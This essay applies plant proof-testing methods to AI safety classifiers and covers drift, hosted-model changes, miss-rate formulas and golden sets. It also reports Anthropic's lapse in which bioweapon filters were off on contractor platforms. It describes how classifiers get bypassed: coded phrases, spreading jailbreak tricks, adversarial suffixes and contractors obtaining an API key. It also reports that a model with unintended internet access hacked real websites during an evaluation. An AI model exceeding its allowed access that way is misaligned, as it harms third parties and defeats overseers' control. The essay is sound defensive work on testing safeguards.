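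In all ten cases with more false alarms, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so an engineer would call these safe failures. The eleventh case was a dangerous failure. When Mistral's instruction-tuned model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while ROC-AUC fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%.

Yet this dangerous failure would probably be noticed in live use, because the false-alarm rate fell about eighteenfold at the same time. If a service received a million items a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its traffic resembled the test prompts, daily blocks would fall from about 10,700 to about 900, a drop that anyone plotting the block rate would see.

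Shire and Kim's results also give something close to a coverage figure for two checks. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, a check based on ROC-AUC caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts caught 91.8%, but also flagged about 10% of the undamaged cases. Neither figure is much evidence about misses, because most of the damage was extra false alarms.

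The false-alarm rate also depended on the kind of update. At the worst layer, it was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions, but 21 times its target after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for making models safer. Updates meant to improve safety may therefore be the most likely to disrupt a company's classifier.

A large change inside the model does not prove that the classifier has failed. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) reused probes from base models on their distilled successors, which are the same models fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, although the internal representations had rotated. Shire and Kim point out that on these successors the same probes, at their default threshold, flagged more harmless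 prompts that sound harmful. An operator therefore learns little from the angle of the drift and has to measure what the classifier blocks. A separate classifier that takes only text as input avoids this failure but requires running a second model.

### Hosted classifiers that change

An operator who rents a classifier from a vendor may not know that it has changed. The best-documented case is Perspective. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested it in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web that came with Perspective scores from before September 2020. When they rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number with a toxicity score above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from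 toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic.

A site that blocked comments scoring above 0.5 throughout those years would have ended up blocking about half as many of these texts, with no change to its own software. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether the site would have been missing more harmful comments or wrongly blocking fewer harmless ones, because the study had no independent labels. Jigsaw retrained the model partly to correct known biases, so some of the change may have been an improvement.

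Some of the drop may also come from how the collection was built. Its makers chose sentences by their Perspective scores and deliberately took far more high-scoring ones than ordinary web text contains. Choosing this way picks up many sentences that the old version had scored too high by chance, and an equally strict new version would tend to score them lower. This selection effect doesn't explain all of Pozzobon and colleagues' findings. They also rescored the output of 37 language models from HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

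Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain changes of this size. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for updates but told users that it couldn't announce every one and that scores might change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues add that users couldn't stay on a fixed version and had no log of changes.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. A site that still depends on Perspective, and whose software lets comments through when the classifier returns an error, will stop filtering comments when the service ends. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which researchers can compare with a replacement's scores.

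Other vendors also change their models behind a fixed name. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns customers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. The documented name, omni-moderation-latest, has no version number. On Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported in a post titled *content filter severity downgrade previously block* that the Azure content filter had begun to give lower severity ratings to inputs it used to block. The customer asked for a history of changes and whether the filter had become more accurate, become less sensitive or developed a temporary fault. This is one customer's account, but the customer was right to ask, because lower ratings alone don't show which of these happened.

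### New content and new policies

The remaining two failures require no change to the classifier. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated moderation, describes threats that change faster than classifiers trained on a fixed set of examples can follow. Older models may catch a familiar insult but miss sarcasm or a coded phrase. Abuse in a new code does not change the block rate or the average confidence. Even a perfect score on last year's test items does not show whether the classifier can catch a phrase that people invented last month.

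Slang usually spreads over weeks or months, so this is the one failure on the list that resembles slow wear in a valve. But a trick for getting past a filter can reach thousands of people in a day. The speed of this decay, where someone has measured it, matters a great deal in choosing the test interval.

A classifier can also start making errors when the definition of harm changes, even if the content stays the same. If a company decides that its chatbot may no longer give detailed advice on extreme fasting, every such answer the classifier passes from that day is a miss, although passing it was correct the day before. Vendors change their definitions too. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's open moderation model, out of their main comparisons because the list of hazards had changed as well as the model.

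Labels can also be inconsistent with the policy from the start. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's instructions let human raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition, so the model learned a broader definition than the one given to users.

Some newer classifiers take the written policy as input, so an operator can change the definition without retraining. Hartmann and colleagues object that operators track versions of these policies no more carefully than vendors tracked versions of their models. The test items also need to be kept current. If their labels still follow the old policy, a classifier that also follows it will get a perfect score, and the operator will find the fault only by checking the labels against the current policy.

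## Adapting the calculation to a learned classifier

The plant formula gives PFDavg. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is its miss rate, averaged over a year or so. Several of the formula's assumptions don't hold for a classifier. Most need only a small correction, but it is harder to correct for the assumptions that failures occur at a steady rate and that demands are independent of failures.

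### Where the plant's assumptions break

Unlike a valve stem, which corrodes even if nobody touches it, a classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't wear out. They will score the same text the same way in ten years. Nearly all the listed ways a classifier can stop working therefore begin with a change around the model, such as a forgotten route, a raised threshold or a new code word, and λ has to account for those changes.

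The changes also affect every copy at once. If a company runs its classifier on a thousand servers, a code word that gets past one copy gets past them all, so β, in the terms used for redundant valves, is 100%. A plant can estimate a failure rate by pooling the histories of 25 similar valves, but the classifier's operator has only one history.

A perfect test returns a valve's probability of failure to zero, but it lowers a classifier's only to a baseline miss rate, m₀.

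Frequent demands are not a serious problem for the formula. Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* limits its use to cases where λT and DT are both far below 1, with D being the number of demands a year. If demands are more frequent, the formula overstates the risk, because a real emergency often exposes a failed valve before the next test does. A classifier that receives 1,000 harmful items a day has a D of 365,000. But its misses leave no trace, so a gap stays open until a test or a review finds it, and the operator can't count on the formula to overstate the risk.

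The source of the demands matters much more. Knowing that a reactor's valve is stuck doesn't raise the pressure, but people who want harmful answers look for gaps in a classifier, tell each other about them and send more requests through them. The calculation should therefore use the share of traffic that a gap will carry once people know about it, which may be far larger than its share on the first day. Attackers can also reuse their work. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged reprint of the international technical report TR 5469, inputs crafted to fool one model generally also fool models with other architectures.

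The rate observed last year may not hold next year either. If an operator counted six new kinds of harmful content last year, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 2 to 13 a year, even assuming that rate is constant. The rate can also change, for instance when the product launches in a new country or members of an online forum start trying to jailbreak it.

Finally, a repair may not make the classifier as good as new. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that training data added to reduce one risk can disturb a model's handling of others. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) concludes that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. Collecting examples, retraining a classifier and checking the result can take weeks, so the formula should include repair time.

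### A formula for the average miss rate

With these changes, the average miss rate is approximately

m̄ ≈ m₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ·sᵢ·[Cᵢ·τ/2 + (1 − Cᵢ)·T/2 + rᵢ]

The sum runs over the failure modes. For each mode i, fᵢ is the number of events per year, Cᵢ is the share of them that the routine test reveals, rᵢ is the average repair time in years, and sᵢ is the share of all harmful traffic that gets through only because of an event. This definition of sᵢ excludes baseline misses so that they aren't counted twice. For example, if someone switches off a classifier with a baseline miss rate m₀ of 5%, s is 95%.

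The expression in square brackets is the average time a gap stays open. Multiplying it by f gives the average number of gaps open at any moment, just as a shop that receives ten customers an hour, each staying half an hour, has five customers inside on average. Multiplying that number by s gives the lost traffic.

For a valve, λτ/2 is an approximation that holds only when λτ is small, because a failed valve can't fail again until someone repairs it. A classifier, however, can accumulate many gaps between tests. If new code words create gaps at a rate of λ a year and a perfect test clears them every τ years, the average number of open gaps at time t after a test is λt. The mean over the whole interval is exactly λτ/2, however large λτ is.

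A single switch behaves like the valve. Once someone has turned the classifier off, nobody can turn it off again, and the average probability that it is off is

1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ)

At λτ = 1 this gives 0.37, while λτ/2 gives 0.5. At λτ = 6 it gives 0.83, while λτ/2 gives an impossible 3. An operator who tests for such a failure often enough to keep λτ below 0.1, the same limit as for a valve, can use λτ/2. Adding up the lost shares also works only for small gaps, because large gaps can overlap and the total can't exceed 100%. For gaps of about 1% each, the overlap hardly matters.

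### Six new kinds of content a year

Suppose six new kinds of harmful content appear each year, each making up 1% of harmful traffic, and the classifier catches none of them until someone retrains it. The operator runs a routine test every month, which reveals half of the new kinds, and a full review every year, which reveals the rest. Leaving out repair time for now, the added misses are

6 × 0.01 × [0.5 × (1/12)/2 + 0.5 × 1/2] = 0.06 × 0.271 = 0.016

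The average miss rate rises by 1.6 percentage points, for example from 5% to 6.6%. If the service receives 1,000 harmful items a day, about 5,900 more get through over the year. The table shows results for other test plans, in percentage points of harmful traffic.

| Coverage C | Routine test | Full review | Found part | Missed part | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | yearly | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
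| 50% | monthly | yearly | 0.13 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 50% | fortnightly | yearly | 0.06 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 80% | monthly | yearly | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | monthly | every 6 months | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Testing every fortnight instead of every month barely changes the result. A gap the monthly test can reveal stays open for about two weeks on average, and one it can't reveal stays open for six months, so nearly all the added misses come from the second kind. Raising coverage to 80% halves them, and a second full review each year does almost as well. With monthly tests and a yearly review, gaps the test can't reveal cause most of the added misses until coverage passes 92%.

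A two-week repair time adds 0.23 points, nearly twice the part that comes from failures found by testing, assuming monthly tests with 50% coverage. Cutting repair time to one week would remove 0.12 points, more than the 0.07 removed by testing every fortnight instead of every month.

The miss rate also rises through the year, which the average doesn't show. Just before the full review, the miss rate is about 8.3%, because the classifier is missing an average of three kinds of content that the routine test can't reveal, plus a few that arrived recently.

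A different failure mode can reverse the advice. Suppose someone accidentally switches the classifier off once every two years, and the monthly test always reveals it. This adds 0.5 × 0.95 × 1/24, or 2 points, which is more than all six kinds of new content combined. A daily test would cut that to 0.07 points. Coverage is already perfect here, so only the interval and the repair time can be improved. Each failure mode therefore needs its own term in the sum, and an operator who runs different tests for different modes should give each mode its own τ.

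Determined users can change the result of this example more than any choice of test plan can. If one of the six new kinds is a trick that spreads until it accounts for 20% of harmful traffic, that trick alone adds 5.4 percentage points to the average miss rate at 50% coverage, four times as much as the other five together, and brings the rate to about 11.8%. That figure is probably too high, since a widely known trick is easier for the operator to find, but the estimate of s still deserves more care than the choice between monthly and fortnightly tests.

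### Miss rates above 10%

SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a PFDavg below 0.1, so a miss rate of 11.8% is too high for any SIL. Some classifiers start with a much higher miss rate, such as the Mistral probe in Shire and Kim's experiment, which missed 26% of harmful prompts before the update that damaged it. A miss rate of 6.6% meets the SIL 1 limit but isn't enough to claim SIL 1, because the standards also require robust design and verification.

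Plants have many functions this weak. Wood, an engineer at the chemical company Ineos ChlorVinyls, reports that a review at its Runcorn site in England classified 4,460 protective systems and put 72% of them below SIL 1. The systems below SIL 1, which the site calls "safety enhancing", are mostly alarms and simple interlocks with a required PFDavg between 0.1 and 1. IEC 61511 doesn't apply to them, but HSE still calls for periodic proof tests in its guidance. After an inspection, HSE asked the site to review how it tested them.

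Wood proposes testing such functions less often and less thoroughly than SIL 1 functions. A typical interval is two to four years. Functions that guard only against minor injuries need no test, because it would cost more than it saved. Functions that face more than two demands a year also need no test, because a demand is far more likely than a test to reveal a failure. For simple systems, a successful operation within the last year or so can replace a test if records show that the whole system worked. If the sensor measures a continuous quantity such as pressure, independent evidence must also confirm that it acted at the correct setting.

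Little of this suits a classifier. At 1,000 demands a day, it would easily qualify for exemption, but its failures on those demands aren't visible. Credit for successful operation partly works. A normal number of blocks this morning is good evidence that the classifier is switched on, but not that it catches a new code word.

The case for weaker tests depends on a wide reliability margin. Wood's weak functions have one because they use much the same hardware as the SIL 1 functions, which makes them far more reliable than they need to be. For example, technicians check one level switch every two years with a test button and replace it after 20 years. The button reveals only 52% of the sensor's hidden failures, yet the PFDavg of the switch and its signal unit is 0.002, one-fiftieth of the limit of 0.1. A classifier that misses 26% of harmful items even at its best has no such margin.

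Weighing the cost of a test against the harm it prevents still applies to a classifier, and it leads to more testing because each test item costs so little to run.

### The dispute over failure rates

Wood calls calculating PFDavg for these weak functions "a fairly pointless exercise" because every system has a PFDavg of 1 or less. Engineers who work on learned components disagree about whether a failure rate for such a component is even meaningful.

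Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) set numerical targets for learned components in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They start from a tolerable level of risk for a whole system, such as an underwater robot, and use fault trees to work out what each component must achieve. For a classifier, they measure the probability that it misclassifies a randomly chosen input. To estimate it, they combine the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, with evidence on how often small changes to an input produce a wrong verdict. They argue that the apparent randomness of machine learning makes probabilistic claims necessary.

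Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose adding a margin derived from learning theory to the measured error, so that the true error stays below the total with a stated probability. They would then use that total to calculate the hazard rate of the whole system. They acknowledge that the best bounds for deep networks at the time were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors, and that the method assumes test and training data come from the same distribution.

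The opposing view is that a classifier's gaps are systematic failures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a *systematic failure* as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove. A classifier's failure to recognize a code word fits this definition because the classifier will miss the word every time until someone retrains it. No physical process makes such gaps appear at a steady rate.

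IEC 61508 handles systematic failures in software mainly through disciplined development. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that its software part doesn't require engineers to quantify failure probabilities, and that nobody has a practical way to determine them for new software. An annex offers a statistical method based on past operation, but only for software that hasn't changed at all. A hosted classifier that its vendor keeps retraining could never build up such a record. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current standards don't permit a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements, but one of the five ways they propose to make learned components acceptable is to evaluate the dangerous failure rate quantitatively.

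The two sides are partly talking about different numbers. The baseline m₀ is a real proportion because, although each verdict may be deterministic, the mix of items that users send varies, and an operator can sample it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text accepts that testing can't give a hard upper limit on a model's error rate but can give a confidence interval, provided that the test data are similar enough to the data in use. People who hunt for gaps try to break that condition by sending items unlike the test data.

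The event rate f, however, is a forecast of what users, vendors and colleagues will do. The objection seems right about f, and an average miss rate of 6.6% calculated from it shouldn't support a claim to any SIL.

The formula is still useful for comparing test plans. Because f and s multiply the whole bracket, raising coverage from 50% to 80% halves the added misses in the example whether six or twenty new kinds of content appear each year. An operator can reject fortnightly testing without knowing f or s. This no longer works when several failure modes have to be covered by the same budget, because their relative sizes then matter. The comparison also always needs a believable value of C.

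The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests including rare events with severe consequences in the test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. An operator could weight s the same way, so that a missed request for help with a nerve agent counts for more than a missed insult.

### TR 5469 and TS 22440

No published international standard settles the dispute. TR 5469, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC published in January 2024, describes risks and available methods but sets no requirements. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards don't yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

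A successor with requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. ISO lists its three parts (requirements, guidance and examples of application) as committee drafts at stage 30.60, meaning the period for votes and comments has closed. IEC's project record for the examples part, *Artificial Intelligence*, dates that step to April 10, 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, the requirements part covers AI used within a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Engineers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. ISO also lists an earlier-stage working draft, TS 25570, on assessing the reliability of AI systems, which may be closer to the problem of estimating a miss rate.

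It is unclear how far any of this will apply to a chat service. TR 5469 uses IEC 61508's definition of harm, which is physical injury, or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent arguably protects against such harm, but a filter for insults probably doesn't. The operator of an insult filter still has to do the same calculation.

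## Testing the whole path from input to block

IEC 61511 lets engineers test a sensor, its logic and its valve on different days, as long as they test all three, but separate tests can miss the connections between the parts. For example, one technician might apply pressure to a transmitter and see the right value on a control-room display. Another might later enter a high reading in the logic and watch the valve close. If the display and the logic receive the transmitter's signal through different wires, both tests can pass without anyone testing the wire to the logic, which must work for the valve to close in an emergency.

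In *How to develop SIF proof tests*, published in Control Global, William Mostia advises engineers to overlap partial tests of a safety instrumented function (SIF) so that together they exercise the whole function. Mostia also recommends testing the function end to end when it is new and again during later planned shutdowns.

Technicians test most shutdown valves while the plant is down, with no pressure difference across the valve, which Mostia calls the least demanding condition. A valve that closes easily in such a test may still stick against full flow. Operators rarely agree to trip a running plant for a test, so engineers compensate by fitting stronger actuators and comparing each closing time with earlier ones.

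When technicians test a function while the plant runs, they may bypass it so that the test doesn't shut down production. IEC 61511 requires other measures to keep the plant safe in the meantime. If a technician then forgets to remove the bypass, the test has caused the kind of hidden failure it was meant to find. The sensor still reads correctly and the valve still moves when someone commands it directly, but the function won't act in an emergency. Mostia recommends a final inspection, with a double check that the function is back in service.

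According to HSE, some sites use test methods that miss failures in backup channels or diagnostic functions. HSE lists a contract research report, CRR 428/2002, among the documents related to its inspection guidance, and Mostia cites that report for information on what British companies do.

Mostia warns engineers not to assume that software logic still works after its first test, because undocumented, unauthorised and untested changes can accumulate over the years. This warning applies most directly to classifiers, since the software around a chat service may change every day.

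### Why an offline score can't reveal a missing connection

Engineers usually measure a classifier offline by loading the model, running it on a stored set of harmful texts and counting how many it flags. Those texts never pass through the website, the phone app, the settings or the time-out rule, so the score is the same whether the classifier checks inputs from every route or from none.

Suppose route j carries a share wⱼ of all harmful traffic, and aⱼ is 1 if the classifier is connected to that route and 0 if it isn't. With a baseline miss rate of m₀ on every connected route, the miss rate of the whole service is

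M = 1 − (1 − m₀) Σ wⱼaⱼ

The offline score measures only m₀. If m₀ is 5% and the classifier doesn't run on overnight batch jobs that carry 10% of harmful traffic, M is 14.5%. Retraining the model to cut m₀ to 2% would improve the offline score but lower M only to 11.8%. Running the old model on the batch jobs as well would lower M to 5%.

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* that its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of an offline test set of disguised harmful biology questions. The same classifiers blocked nothing on one of the company's own routes for the next eleven months.

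### The gap in Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Contractors also give Anthropic feedback on its models by rating answers or holding conversations on separate platforms. Until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through those platforms. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

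The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing went to any reviewer. In a plant, this would be like leaving a bypass in place with its alarm disconnected. Anyone looking for the gap in the data afterwards would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic concedes that many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable people who might seek such weapons. It says such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

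The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered the gap or what it changed to close it. In the same month, an outside tip alerted the company to a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly, and had used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers that could block content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The tip may have prompted a wider check that found the missing classifiers, but this is a guess based only on the dates.

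To find out what had passed through the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

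Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably didn't raise real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This seems reasonable, but Sonnet 5 has its own miss rate, and in the review as reported, staff read only the transcripts it had flagged. It also read only people's messages, not the model's answers, so it could have missed harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Conversation length matters because Anthropic assumed in 2025, with stated uncertainty, that an amateur would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make such a weapon. But those queries could be spread over many short conversations, and the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months.

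In the red-teaming transcripts, people deliberately sent harmful requests through an unguarded route hundreds of times, but apparently nobody concluded that the classifier was missing. Some of them may have expected unrestricted access, since a red-teamer who studies the model itself doesn't want a filter in the way. Sending those requests was most of an end-to-end test, but the test also needs someone who expects a block and notices when it doesn't come.

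### What Anthropic had promised to test

Anthropic had planned for this kind of failure. In its May 2025 report, it committed to keeping an inventory of its deployed models "across different surfaces" (its various products and interfaces) and to assessing whether it could still provide classifiers and monitoring on each. It also said it was already conducting "ongoing testing for consistency in the performance of our safeguards across product surfaces". A footnote covers periods when the output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful queries. Anthropic considered these somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question in a domain) is available, but it expected such outages to be rare.

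These statements are hard to reconcile with an eleven-month gap that opened the same month. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic did test the surfaces on its list, but the list left out the human-feedback platforms, which aren't a product that anyone buys. Anthropic now acknowledges that its first Risk Report, a full review published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, also "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

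Anthropic has since raised its February risk level from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, describes this as a quiet retroactive change to the category for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The company also believes that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. This inference is right, because a gap that lasted eleven months is evidence about how the company looks for such problems as well as about the one flag.

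Another of Anthropic's lapses supports testing the whole path. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of an evaluation, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Here too, people relied on a barrier without checking that it was there. A script that tried to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would have revealed the access on the first day.

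It isn't known how common such gaps are at other companies. Anthropic says it disclosed its own partly so that other developers would look for theirs, but according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable.

### How the test interval limits exposure

The 133 million exchanges over eleven months average about 12 million a month. If an operator tests the route at regular intervals and fixes any gap as soon as a test finds it, the length of the interval limits how many exchanges can pass unguarded.

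| Test interval | Most exchanges before a test finds the gap | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 million | 6 million |
| Weekly | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| Daily | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Hourly | 17,000 | 8,000 |

The averages apply to a gap that opens at a random time between two tests. Anthropic's gap was there from the start, so the full end-to-end test that Mostia recommends for a new function would have found it before the first contractor logged in, and every later test would have been another chance to find it.

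These figures count exchanges, nearly all of them harmless, so they measure exposure rather than harm. Anthropic's review flagged about one transcript per 110,000 exchanges.

The table also applies only to routes that the operator knows about. Let p be the probability that a route with a gap is in the inventory, and suppose that a gap on an unlisted route lasts as long as Anthropic's did. With weekly tests, the expected worst-case exposure in millions of exchanges is

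2.8p + 133(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 this comes to 15.8 million, of which 13.3 million is due to the chance that the route isn't listed. Testing daily instead of weekly reduces the total only to 13.7 million, while raising p to 0.95 and keeping the weekly test reduces it to 9.3 million. This is the same result as for a valve with a weak proof test, except that the inventory now sets the coverage.

### Listing the routes

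An inventory that engineers write from memory will leave out systems they don't think of as products. The model servers' record of who calls them is a better source. Every request uses computing power, whether it comes from a customer, a contractor or a colleague's overnight script, and someone usually accounts for that power. The operator can compare the callers with the inventory every day and treat any unlisted caller as a fault. This check would have shown that Anthropic's human-feedback platforms were sending a large number of requests but were missing from the inventory.

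Each entry should state which classifiers the route must have, where their verdicts go and who is responsible for the route. It must also cover the settings that change the path. If a flag can switch off the classifier for some accounts on a route, traffic with the flag and traffic without it follow different routes, and a test of one doesn't show whether the other works.

Some routes deliberately have no blocking classifier. For example, Anthropic exempts certain customers after vetting them by hand. These routes also belong in the inventory, with a reason and an expiry date for each exemption. Their tests should check that logging still works and that only approved accounts have access. A company can also make accidental exemptions harder to create. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August 2026, describes controls the company was building to stop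 employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than intended.

### Sending the test item

The test item has to be something that a working classifier will certainly block and that does no harm if it gets through. Antivirus software has used such an item for decades, the EICAR test file, which is a short harmless string that scanners treat as a virus. An operator could train a classifier to block a similar string, but a programmer might implement this as a simple text match in front of the model, and the test would then pass even if the model had crashed. A safer choice is an ordinary question that the classifier scores far above the threshold but whose answer is useless to an attacker, such as a request for the recipe of an invented nerve agent. A classifier generally gives the same text the same score, so a single failure to block an item it blocked before is enough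 to justify an alarm.

The tester has to look for the classifier's own verdict, because the model may refuse a harmful request even when the classifier isn't working. A chat model has usually learned to refuse such requests by itself, and Anthropic lists this training and the classifiers as separate layers of defence. If the classifier is missing and the model declines, a tester who checks only that no harmful answer came back will record a pass.

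The input classifier can hide a fault in the output classifier in the same way, because a blocked request produces no answer for the output classifier to check. Redundant sensors in a plant can also hide each other's faults. To reach the output classifier, the tester can send a request that looks innocent but leads the model to write the forbidden text, such as a request to join two harmless halves of the test string.

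The test item should also be sent under the same conditions as real traffic. Engineers' and contractors' accounts may carry different internal flags, so the operator needs a test account of every type that real users have. The operator should also test long conversations at the busiest hour, because a short message sent at four in the morning won't reveal a classifier that times out under those conditions.

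The alarm can't depend on the system under test. If the software logs an error whenever a harmful item gets through, a flag that switches off logging also suppresses the error. The program that sends the test items should therefore keep its own list of them and raise the alarm if the log doesn't show a matching block within, say, ten minutes, whatever the reason.

This alarm needs a test too. Mostia asks technicians to test diagnostic alarms whenever the reliability calculation takes credit for them. The operator of a classifier can keep a dummy route with no users and no classifier, and send it the same test items as the other routes. The dummy route should fail every time. If it passes, the test is faulty, and passes on the other routes can't be trusted until someone finds the fault.

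## Building a golden set and estimating what it misses

An end-to-end test shows that a route has a working classifier, but it uses an item that any working classifier would block. To measure how much harmful content the classifier recognizes, the operator needs to score every version of it on a *golden set*, a fixed, labelled collection of harmful and harmless items.

### Choosing the items

The golden set takes its content categories from the company's written policy and its test conditions, such as very long inputs or coded phrases, from the list of ways a classifier can fail unnoticed. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *POLY-GUARD* how to turn policies into test items. They gathered more than 150 policy documents, from social networks' rules to the EU's AI Act, and extracted over 400 categories of risk and 1,000 specific rules. They then used language models with few safety restrictions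 to write items that break each rule. An operator with a list of rules like this can see which ones have no test items yet.

A golden set needs more than plainly worded requests. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five leading safety classifiers had all caught and appended text designed to mislead the classifiers. IBM's Granite Guardian (5B) then missed 93% of the items on average, and the Allen Institute's WildGuard missed 20%.

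Each past incident should also supply a few items, including rewordings that nobody has used yet, so the operator will notice if a later version reopens the gap.

A classifier that blocked everything would catch every harmful item, so the set also needs harmless near-misses, which resemble harmful items but break no rule. A typical near-miss is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Kang and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each harmful item. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses three public test sets. One of them, XSTest, has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words.

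Near-misses also show the side effects of repairs. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks. The new version stopped far more attacks, but its false-alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

### Writing down the labelling rules

Reasonable people disagree about borderline items, so labellers need written rules. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), a study of how researchers grade jailbreak attempts, found that rulings on how to apply the rubric, made after the labelling, raised the measured share of answers that weren't refusals by 16.3 points. The grader was the same throughout. An operator who hopes to detect a 5-point fall in recall can't let changes in the rules shift the results that much between two tests.

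Some test items need an expert to label them. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading people about that risk. A labeller who didn't know the term would probably mark the request harmless. For the paper, specialists labelled 2,275 test items from finance, medicine and law. On those items, a classifier trained for the three fields beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

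For their training data, Choi and colleagues used three language models as labellers and kept an item only if at least two of them chose exactly the same category. This removed 4.8% of the specialist items. The rule makes sense for training, but it is riskier for a golden set. Labellers tend to disagree about items near the boundary, where the classifier is also likely to be wrong, so dropping those items raises the classifier's score. It is safer to keep them and report their results separately.

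### Comparing versions on the same items

A fixed set makes it easy to compare two versions of a classifier, because only the items on which their verdicts differ matter. Suppose the new version misses b harmful items that the old one caught, and catches c that the old one missed. With n harmful items in total, recall changes by

(c − b)/n

If the two versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a new catch as a new miss. Five new misses with no new catches would then happen by chance only 1 time in 32, so five changed verdicts can be enough to reject a new version. If the operator drew fresh items for each version instead, detecting a fall in recall from 95% to 90% would take about 340 harmful items per version.

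Anthropic made a comparison of this kind in May 2025, using successful attacks that outsiders had found in an early version of its classifiers. The previous system blocked 93.1% of them and the new one 98.3%, so the miss rate fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. This is convincing evidence that the new system misses fewer attacks, but less convincing evidence of how many fewer, because attacks tend to work best on the system they were developed against, and people had developed these against an earlier one.

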